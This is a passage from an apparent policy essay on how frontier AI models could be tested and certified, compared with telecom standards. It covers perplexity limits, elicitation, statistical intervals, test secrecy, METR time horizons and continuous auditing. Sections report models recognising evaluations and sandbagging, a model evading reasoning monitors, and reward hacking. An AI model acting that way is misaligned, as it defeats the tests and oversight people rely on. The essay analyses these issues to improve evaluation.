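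California's penalties could even reward vagueness. A developer that promises to delay release if its model completes 20 steps of a simulated attack risks a penalty from the attorney general if it breaks that promise, and it would run much less risk by promising only to "consider further safeguards where appropriate". ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but California's frameworks are public, so researchers and competitors can at least criticise a weak one.

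A supervisor can reduce the problem by asking every developer the same questions, as Korea's ministry could with its reports. The AI Office has more companies to compare, but would still be comparing their methods rather than their models.

To compare the models, the AI Office would have to run the same test on each. Paskov and colleagues note that the AI Act lets the office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. They also warn that rigid standards could hold back a fast-changing field. An official test could be less rigid because the office could replace it without waiting for CEN and CENELEC. But 36 people can't test every model thoroughly, and a developer facing a large fine would challenge any result that another laboratory couldn't reproduce.

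## Can frontier evaluations be specified and repeated like telecom tests?

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories' competence, helps telecom laboratories produce results that others can reproduce. It contains no tests of its own, but it requires a laboratory to:

- validate its method, which means showing that the method suits its purpose
- estimate its measurement uncertainty, or how far the result could be off
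- apply a stated decision rule when it declares a pass or fail, so that readers know how it dealt with the uncertainty
- check its results, including by comparison with other laboratories where possible.

The test of a phone's transmit power meets all of these requirements. Frontier evaluations don't have to be as precise to qualify, because a laboratory may estimate uncertainty from theory or experience when a rigorous calculation isn't possible. Validation and repeatability are harder requirements for them to meet.

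### No unit of danger

A laboratory can validate a power measurement because everyone agrees on what a watt is. Nobody has an equivalent unit for how dangerous a model is, so evaluators count something related to danger, such as the steps a model completes in a simulated attack or the questions it answers about viruses.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testers that includes the British and Korean institutes, addresses this problem in its guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) advises them to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test, then document whether the test measures it directly, is only related to it, or predicts it.

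A multiple-choice virology exam measures a model's knowledge of virology fairly directly. The danger is that an untrained person could make a virus with the model's help, but whether they could also depends on laboratory skills and materials. Evaluators could measure this danger more closely by comparing novices who do harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Such a study takes much longer than an exam, and evaluators must still judge how performance on harmless work relates to the ability to make a weapon.

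The network's document covers only existing automated evaluations, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Leaving out most of what a frontier safety evaluation involves probably made it easier for the members to agree.

### The argument over perplexity

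In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a number that developers could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It comes from the model's "loss":

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

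perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. Raising that probability to 50% would improve both, lowering the loss to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty.

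Perplexity has some qualities of a good telecom measurement. It gives a single number, and it keeps falling as models improve, whereas scores on ordinary benchmarks level off near 100%. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. But Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). By contrast, engineers set the limit for a phone's power based on their understanding of what too much power would do.

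Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet:

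| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or measure the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished model could be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. A limit on pretraining could also push developers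 towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

Two developers' perplexities aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the results are:

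90 ÷ 100 = 0.90

90 ÷ 130 = 0.69

The second model seems far ahead only because its tokens are shorter. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the developers would also need to use the same text. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which outsiders don't have. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text.

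Even a perfectly comparable limit on perplexity would leave a lot of room for progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that openly available models with constant perplexity became more capable 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading developers' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

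Kaplan argues convincingly against using loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies could probably agree on measurements more easily than on the limits.

Neither perplexity nor a general capability index measures danger. A developer could remove texts about dangerous viruses from the training data without much effect on either number, and the resulting model might be much less useful for making a weapon.

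Training compute, which Korean and Californian law already use, is also becoming less informative. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Laws with that threshold could therefore miss some of the most capable models, although Korea counts operations cumulatively, so its law might still cover some of them.

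### Running the same test in different countries

Telecom laboratories can check their work by measuring the same phone and comparing the results. Government AI testers have begun to do something similar.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise in February 2025 to examine how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The aim was a shared method of testing across languages, which a laboratory that works only in English couldn't develop alone.

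The network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Nine members took part, including Korea but not the United States. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the work as an effort to align the members' approaches to testing agents, so it was closer to developing a method than to checking laboratories that already had one.

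One difficulty was deciding what counted as a failure. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that automated and human graders may disagree because they take different views of a task and its context. Suppose an agent sends a colleague a project summary that includes a client's phone number. One grader might call this a leak, while another might think the colleague needs the number. A clearer rule about who may see the number might settle the disagreement, but more precise equipment wouldn't.

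Singapore and Korea followed this up with their 2026 test of data leaks. They agreed on the grading criteria and the main features of the software that connects a model to its tools. Each institute then built its own test environment to see whether the differences affected the findings. If an agent protected data in one environment but not in the other, the testers would know that its score depended partly on who had built the test. The mobile industry validates test cases separately on each manufacturer's equipment for much the same reason.

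These exercises are still easier than the comparisons a certification system would need. The institutes cooperate and have no reason to want a particular result. Commercial laboratories would compete for developers' business and would have to follow a written method without consulting each other about every ambiguity. They would also need to test exactly the same version of a model several times, because its answers to the same question can vary.

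### One model, two scores

Two laboratories can test the same model on the same questions and get very different results because they elicit its abilities differently. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments. It scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. The test's organiser, ARC Prize, verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

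The setup can also change which model looks best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). That was higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same setup but lower than Astra's score on the adapted one. If the threshold for stronger protections had been 80%, neither model would have reached it on the standard setup.

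The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but standardise prompts and settings only as far as the test's purpose requires. A company choosing between two models for the same software may want identical conditions. A government that wants to know what a determined criminal could do with a model needs to see its best performance, because the criminal can also adapt the setup.

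A more skilled AI laboratory usually finds more capability, whereas a more skilled radio laboratory gets closer to a phone's true power, which could be above or below a less skilled laboratory's reading. The AI laboratory also can't be sure when it has found all of a model's capability. Two competent laboratories could follow the same instructions to "elicit the model's best performance" and report scores of 70% and 100%.

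Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers keep changing a prompt until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the prompt may suit only those questions. They can avoid this by developing the prompt on one set and testing it on another. The network also recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The capability scores in the perplexity dispute have a similar weakness. Anthropic scored Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. The three-point gap may therefore partly reflect the different configurations. The much larger gaps between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are harder to explain this way.

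### What does 60% mean?

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 50 independent hacking tasks and it completes 30 of them, or 60%. The developer has promised stronger protections if the model can complete more than 50% of tasks of this kind. The laboratory has tested only a sample of the possible tasks, so it needs to calculate how far the result might be off. The usual approximation is:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069

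95% interval = 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.069, or about 46% to 74%

The interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the test hasn't settled whether the model crosses it.

The laboratory could use more tasks, but precision improves only with the square root of their number. Halving the interval takes four times as many:

| Tasks | Completed | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 74% |
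| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

With 200 tasks, the whole interval is above 50%. Writing another 150 good hacking tasks could be expensive, especially if experts have to attempt each one to gauge its difficulty.

The tasks also need to be independent. If the original 50 tasks were five nearly identical versions of each of ten puzzles, the laboratory might have only ten independent pieces of evidence. A score of 60% on ten tasks gives a rough interval of 30% to 90%. Running the same 50 tasks four times wouldn't provide 200 independent tasks either, although it would show how consistent the model is.

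Someone still has to choose a decision rule. A lenient rule would require protections only if the whole interval is above 50%, which with 50 tasks means a score of at least 32. A more cautious rule would waive them only if the whole interval is below 50%, which means a score of 18 or less. A model that completes 19 to 31 tasks would therefore need protections under the cautious rule but not under the lenient one.

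The allowance for measurement error in the phone test resembles the lenient rule. The cautious rule suits severe dangers better. It also gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, because a wide interval would count against them.

The confidence interval around a test score covers only chance variation in which tasks the laboratory chose, not errors from a bad setup, a faulty grader or tasks that have little to do with real attacks. With 200 tasks, a laboratory could report a respectable margin of about seven percentage points either way and still underestimate a model's score by 30 points because of poor elicitation. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories should consider every significant source of uncertainty, but AI testers have no reliable way to quantify the error from poor elicitation.

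### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The clue might be a company that doesn't seem to exist, or a password that is suspiciously easy to find. The model could then behave better than it would with a real customer, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reports more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the excerpts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of evaluations and training.

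A model's ability to recognise evaluations can make its results harder to interpret. Anthropic ran an automated audit of misaligned behaviour on four Claude models, and scores improved with model size and strength, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). In a reply to OpenAI, Kaplan uses this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining helps alignment. But Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognising evaluations, as 机器之心 reports. Its better audit result could mean that it behaves better, that it is better at spotting an audit, or both.

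Products in other industries have behaved differently under test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but not on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

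Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so investigators could find it and the company could remove it. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know how to make it stop. Testing under realistic conditions, which worked for cars, is still useful. Testers can base their scenarios on real work, check whether the model behaves differently when it mentions being in a test, and compare the results with its behaviour after release.

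A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. A laboratory that validated its method on one model therefore can't assume the method will work on a successor that is better at recognising tests. In telecom testing, by contrast, a power meter still works when the next phone is more capable.

### Why publishing a test can spoil it

3GPP publishes its tests, so anyone can read them before designing a phone. This is mostly an advantage, because a phone adjusted to pass the power test will transmit at the right power. Manufacturers can also challenge mistakes in the tests.

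An AI developer can train a model to pass a published test without giving it the ability or behaviour the test was supposed to measure. The network warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher than they would on unfamiliar questions. This can happen by accident if the questions are on a website that the developer includes in its training data.

A model that has learned the answers to a capability evaluation could seem more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted a low score could also train the model to fail or refuse those questions. In a safeguard evaluation, a developer could pass by blocking every attack on the published list, while leaving the model vulnerable to similar attacks with different wording.

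Some tests, such as those on biological weapons, would be dangerous to publish even if nobody trained on them, because they include correct answers for the grader.

When test questions are secret, outside experts can't point out errors in the answer key, and a developer has trouble appealing a result without knowing what the model got wrong. A government could also cite security concerns to hide a poor test. Frontier testing needs a way to let outsiders examine the method without revealing all of the test's contents.

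### Partial solutions

One solution is to publish the rules for making a test and keep the questions private. The rules could specify the subjects, difficulty and scoring method, and include a few sample questions. Experts would write several sets of questions according to those rules. If a developer disputed its result, a second laboratory could repeat the test with a fresh set. Similar results would support the original finding, while very different ones would suggest a problem with the test or one of the laboratories.

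Private test questions don't stay private forever. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to record whatever the tester sends. Testing laboratories would need contracts or technical controls to prevent this, and would still have to retire old questions. They could then publish the retired questions so that outsiders could check their quality.

Reference models would help check the laboratories. An organiser could choose a model with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and keep one version unchanged. Several experienced laboratories would test it and agree on an expected range of scores. A new laboratory would have to get a result in that range before testing a frontier model. If the expected score was about 60% and the laboratory got 35%, it would need to find out why, just as a radio laboratory would investigate an implausible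 reading from a known signal.

Testing an older reference model would catch broken software and bad graders, but it wouldn't prove that a laboratory could elicit a newer model's full capabilities. The older model may not be able to use the tools that make its successors dangerous. Organisers would have to keep several reference models and replace them regularly.

The cheapest improvement is standard reporting of elicitation, which doesn't make weak elicitation stronger but does make it harder to hide.

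### What could go into a standard now

Standards bodies could start with the test report, because they don't need to agree on how much danger is acceptable to specify what a laboratory should disclose. An invented report on a hacking test might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the laboratory tested | Exact model version, with refusals switched off |
| Tasks | 200 independent tasks, none published |
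| Elicitation | Prompts and tools for both setups; 10 million tokens per task; two experts for three weeks |
| Result on the standard setup | 48%, with an interval of 41% to 55% |
| Result on the adapted setup | 60%, with an interval of 53% to 67% |
| Check on grading | Two experts reviewed 50 answers and disagreed with the automated grader on two |
| Reference model | 43%, within the expected range |
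| Signs of test recognition | The model described 14 tasks as possible tests |
| Decision rule | Strengthen protections unless the adapted result's whole interval is below 50% |

Regulators can use the standard result to compare models, while the adapted result is a better guide to what a capable attacker might achieve. Reporting only one would be misleading.

Much of this already has support. The network recommends consistent scoring, checks of automated graders against human judgement, and records of how testers changed their prompts. NIST reported in February 2026 that the network's members had reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. The EU's code of practice also requires evaluations to be reproducible, with evidence that their results are sound and apply to real conditions. A reporting standard would give developers and the AI Office a common way to document this.

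An accreditor could then check whether a laboratory calculated its intervals correctly, tested the reference model and kept its questions private. This would be a fairly ordinary application of ISO/IEC 17025, at least for automated tests with clear answers. Tests of agents could use much of the same report, but the test environments would need the sort of comparison Korea and Singapore attempted.

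It is too early to standardise one best setup or a universal pass mark. A fixed setup would miss abilities that a better one could reveal, and a 50% threshold for one set of hacking tasks might be far too strict or too lenient for another. Developers and governments still have to choose thresholds, but they should tie each one to a specific test, explain why that score is worrying and state what protections it triggers. For tests of how models behave when they think nobody is watching, even a detailed report may not be enough, because the results might reflect how well the model recognises that it is being tested.

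## Can standards and certificates keep pace with frontier models?

ISO/IEC's overview of AI testing took about five years to write and came out in November 2025. Work on the red-teaming standard in the same series began in March 2025, and ETRI expects it to be finished in December 2027. When that work began, the best AI models had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, about a year before the standard is due, the best public models could complete tasks that take up to 27 hours.

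How much the slow pace of standard-setting matters depends on what the standard contains. A rule that laboratories must record which version of a model they tested works equally well for weak and strong models, but a list of hacking puzzles could be useless by the time the committee votes on it.

### Measuring the speed of progress

The task lengths come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating human time to the model's chance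 of success. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than how long the AI works. Models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

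Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the rise over any period would be:

rise = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Process | Months | Rise in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between surveillance audits | 12 | 10 times |
| ISO's shortest normal development time | 18 | 32 times |
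| Red-teaming standard, start to planned finish | 33 | about 570 times |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 36 | about 1,000 times |

The 18-month figure comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* by Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. The paper gives ISO's development times as 18, 24 or 36 months.

### Why this isn't a forecast

A thousandfold rise from 27 hours would be 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. METR couldn't measure that with its present method, because human experts would take too long to finish the tasks. Its tasks also have to be coherent pieces of work, so a thousand unrelated 27-hour jobs wouldn't count.

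Small changes in the doubling time also greatly change the projected rise over three years. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days (METR, 2026). The first figure implies a roughly thousandfold rise over three years, and the second about 5,000-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. But even a 10% change either way would put a thousandfold rise anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold.

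Estimates for individual models are even less certain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

A tenfold rise in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

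METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This matters more than the size of the gap, since a constant gap wouldn't change the doubling time.

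It would be a mistake to design a certification system around a thousandfold rise, but the mismatch would remain even with slower growth. If the doubling time were a year, the horizon would still grow eightfold during a three-year certificate.

### What goes out of date?

Many requirements would still apply even in the thousandfold case. A developer should protect employees who report a weak safety test, keep records of its evaluations and decide who can stop a release, whatever its models can do. ISO/IEC 42001 consists mostly of requirements like these.

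Other requirements gradually become less practical. A rule that a person must review everything an AI agent does may be practical for one-hour tasks, but much less so when the reviewer has an afternoon to check the equivalent of 27 hours' work.

Test tasks go out of date fastest. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, just over three months after expanding its task set. AISI's simulated cyberattacks had the same problem once a model could complete all of them.

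However, a threshold can remain useful after models cross it. If a developer promises stronger protections once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, the promise matters most when a model reaches that level. The threshold becomes useless only if every new model easily exceeds it and nobody has decided what should happen next.

### Three clocks

People who complain that certification is too slow may be talking about the time it takes to write a standard, test a model or update a certificate. These delays have different causes, and shortening one may not shorten the others.

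**Writing the standard.** Formal standards bodies are slow partly because they try to get many countries and industries to agree. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described newcomers joining late and reopening questions the committee had almost settled. One estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process, which is as long as some standards take to write.

**Testing before release.** METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Its staff set up access, use a small set of tasks to choose suitable tools, launch around 1,000 runs, and check whether the model cheated or ran out of computing budget. The runs should take about a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force METR to restart some of them. Two weeks would fit into many release schedules, but METR doesn't have enough staff to test every important model.

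Writing new tests may become the bigger problem. If three experts each attempted 50 tasks that take 27 hours each, METR would have to pay for 4,050 hours of work, or about two years of one person's time. Test-writers can use rougher estimates of difficulty, but these make the results less certain.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after a certifier issued it, because the models change constantly. Some thought it would make more sense to certify the organisation instead.

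METR's trend is a poor guide to this last delay, because it mostly compares new models with older ones. A certificate for a particular model can become false if the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or weakens a safeguard, but not because a competitor releases a better model. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when users find a better way to prompt it or a new way around its protections. The thousandfold figure is more relevant to a management-system certificate, which covers whatever models the company releases during the three years.

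### A stable standard with replaceable tests

Standards bodies could put lasting procedures in the main standard and tests in an annex or separate document that specialists revise every few months. Roberts and Ziosi similarly distinguish standards, which set out rules and processes, from specifications, which contain detailed technical requirements. They suggest that benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium, could fill in the details of a broader standard.

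Under the rules in ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a dated reference to a document means only that version, while an undated reference means the latest one. A standard could therefore keep pace with changes to a hacking test by citing it without a date, since it would adopt each new edition automatically.

The disadvantage is that developers would agree to follow tests that nobody had written yet. A government that cited the standard in law would also give power to whoever edited the tests. A notice period would help. For example, a new edition could apply only to models released at least two months after its publication.

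The FCC set a telecom precedent when it moved most of Part 68's technical criteria out of its regulations, which were slow to change. But the engineers who took over the criteria already knew how to measure harms to the network. Moving an AI test into an annex makes the test easier to replace, but doesn't help anyone design a good one.

### Numbered editions and rolling tests

AI testers could also copy 3GPP's numbered releases. They might freeze one edition of a hacking test for six months while they prepared the next. Everyone tested in that period would face the same requirements, and each report would name the edition. At METR's rate, the time horizon would roughly triple in six months, but the test could remain useful if it included tasks well beyond current models.

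The mobile industry validates its test cases individually. AI testers could similarly add new tasks as they become ready and retire those that every model can solve, so they wouldn't have to replace all their tasks at once.

METR's task sets are the closest AI equivalent. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, released version 1.1 in January 2026 and used new, harder tasks for its November results. This is good evidence that a specialist organisation can revise a test much faster than ISO revises a standard. But version 1.1 was already too easy for the best models by May.

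METR's experience also shows that a new edition of a test can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Its January revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. If a law required extra protections at a time horizon of four hours, a model with a three-hour horizon on the old tasks could rise to more than four and a half hours on the new ones, and its developer would reasonably object.

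To avoid this, laboratories would have to run several older models on both editions of the test and adjust the threshold if necessary. That adds work to every revision, but without it a regulator couldn't tell whether a result changed because the model was more dangerous or because the test was different.

Freezing an edition also gives developers time to train for it, so the organisers would have to keep replacing the questions.

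### Continuous auditing

ETSI's answer to out-of-date certificates is to automate much of the audit and repeat it frequently. It published the method, continuous auditing-based conformity assessment, in January 2026. One of its examples is an AI assistant that summarises customers' support requests and might reveal their personal data. For such a system, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company gathers the laws and standards that apply and writes down what they require, such as keeping readable personal data out of summaries and logs.
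2. It turns each requirement into something measurable, such as the share of summaries that contain a phone number. It sets an acceptable limit and decides how often to check.
3. Software collects evidence from logs, test results and other records.
4. The software compares the measurements with the limits.
5. The company reports whether the system still conforms, with links to the evidence.
6. If something is wrong, the company fixes it, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked.

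The people relying on the audit approve the measurements at the start and again after significant changes. A new audit round begins whenever the company deploys a new model. The company can also schedule rounds or start one after a warning sign, such as worse performance or a security problem.

The company can assess itself or give the evidence to an outside body. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which the certifier's computers could renew or revoke automatically using evidence they would receive continuously.

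For a frontier developer, frequent automatic checks could be a good way to confirm that a safeguard is still switched on, that customers are using the version of the model the laboratory tested, and that the safeguard still blocks a changing set of automated attacks. Such checks might have made it easier for Britain's Huawei inspectors to match code to installed software, provided that Huawei couldn't manipulate the checks.

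The method is much less suitable for skilled red teaming or for studies of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work. ETSI wants measurements to be highly automated, but red teaming and novice studies depend on people's time and judgement. ETSI also requires companies to justify pass marks by the system's intended use, which is a poor fit for dangers that come from misuse.

ETSI itself says that continuous auditing works better with precise requirements from harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC haven't finished for high-risk AI.

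Automatic revocation would also cause false alarms. Suppose a certificate requires a safeguard to block at least 95% of attacks. The safeguard really blocks 96%, and software tries 1,000 new attacks every day:

standard error = √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

The measured rate would fall below 95% by chance on about one day in 20, so revoking the certificate each time would be unworkable. A scheme could instead require a second test before revocation, or use more attacks, but it should restrict the model immediately if the first result were very bad.

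The developer would have to maintain monitoring systems, employ people who can turn legal requirements into measurements, and name someone with authority over each risk. A large AI company could afford this more easily than a small one, but money wouldn't prevent false reporting. The developer leads the choice of measurements and supplies the evidence, so a dishonest one could falsify daily data just as it could falsify an annual report.

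The evidence so far is thin. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) presented the method and tested it themselves, on an AI system that answers questions about medical images, so this wasn't an independent trial. They also applied only part of their chosen guidelines. Their proof of concept suggests that the procedure can run on a specialised system, but it doesn't show that an automated audit would detect a dangerous new ability in a general-purpose model.

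### Certificates with expiry conditions

A simpler option is to write on the certificate what would make it invalid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings automatically lose their validity once an important assumption no longer holds. It warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

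They would combine this with continuous checks of things that change quickly and occasional thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

For a frontier model, the conditions might look like this:

| What happens | What should lapse |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Capability and safeguard results |
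| The model gets internet access or a new hacking tool | Capability results for the old set of tools, and any safeguard results that depended on them |
| The developer replaces a filter that blocks dangerous answers | Safeguard results |
| Someone publishes a reliable way around the protections | Safeguard results |
| The company dismantles its incident-response team | The management-system certificate, pending a review |

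The main benefit is that the developer wouldn't have to repeat every test after every change. If the developer replaced only the filter, the laboratory could keep a capability result obtained with the filter off. This works only if the certificate describes the tested configuration in detail.

The hard part is defining a significant change. If every minor update cancelled the certificate, a developer might put off repairing a safeguard to avoid another test. If the rule ignored small changes, a developer could make a large one in stages. Suppose a new test is required only when a quick check shows a rise of at least five percentage points. Four updates that each add three points would not trigger a test if the developer compared each version with the previous one. If the developer instead compared each version with the one the laboratory tested, the second update would trigger a new test.

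The developer will usually know about a change first, so the scheme needs to require developers to report changes and penalize those who hide them. A fixed expiry date is still useful for changes that nobody reports or notices. For a model's safeguard result, expiry after six months would be more sensible than after three years, though there isn't enough experience to say that six months is better than four or nine.

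Korea's mass withdrawal of equipment approvals shows that an authority can cancel certificates on a large scale, but automatic expiry is untested in frontier AI, where most models have no safety certificate. If a model's certificate did expire, its developer would have to decide what to do about millions of users. A lapsed certificate should therefore lead to a specific response, such as switching off the new tool until a laboratory has tested it.

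### Fast drafts and formal approval

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should avoid the newest technical questions, write broad rules for well-understood problems, and work with faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, on detailed tests. Their case study was fairness in language models, but the time pressure is at least as great for dangerous capabilities.

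Groups outside the formal standards bodies are already drafting some standards quickly. METR (2025) describes its staff's contributions to two of them. STREAM, which began with chemical and biological weapons, covers what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. These matters should change more slowly than the test questions, so both standards are good candidates for formal approval.

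ISO and IEC already let an outside organisation write a "publicly available specification" and submit it for approval, so the committee doesn't have to start from nothing. Roberts and Ziosi think this route is still slow compared with AI development, and warn that less thorough scrutiny could let companies write rules that suit themselves.

Companies heavily influence the normal route too. Interviewees said some large technology firms placed experts on several national committees, while civil society representatives struggled to find five hours a week for the work. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent and preferred to work through newer organisations. If those organisations did most of the drafting, the developers would gain more influence over the rules, and a formal vote at the end might come too late to change much.

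The best evidence for partnership is ETSI's republication of 3GPP's specifications. The internet is a cautionary example. ISO had little success developing standards for it because companies and engineers supported newer bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies had a strong reason to agree on internet standards, since both sides of a connection have to follow compatible rules. AI developers have less reason to agree on a safety test, because they can sell their models without all using the same one.

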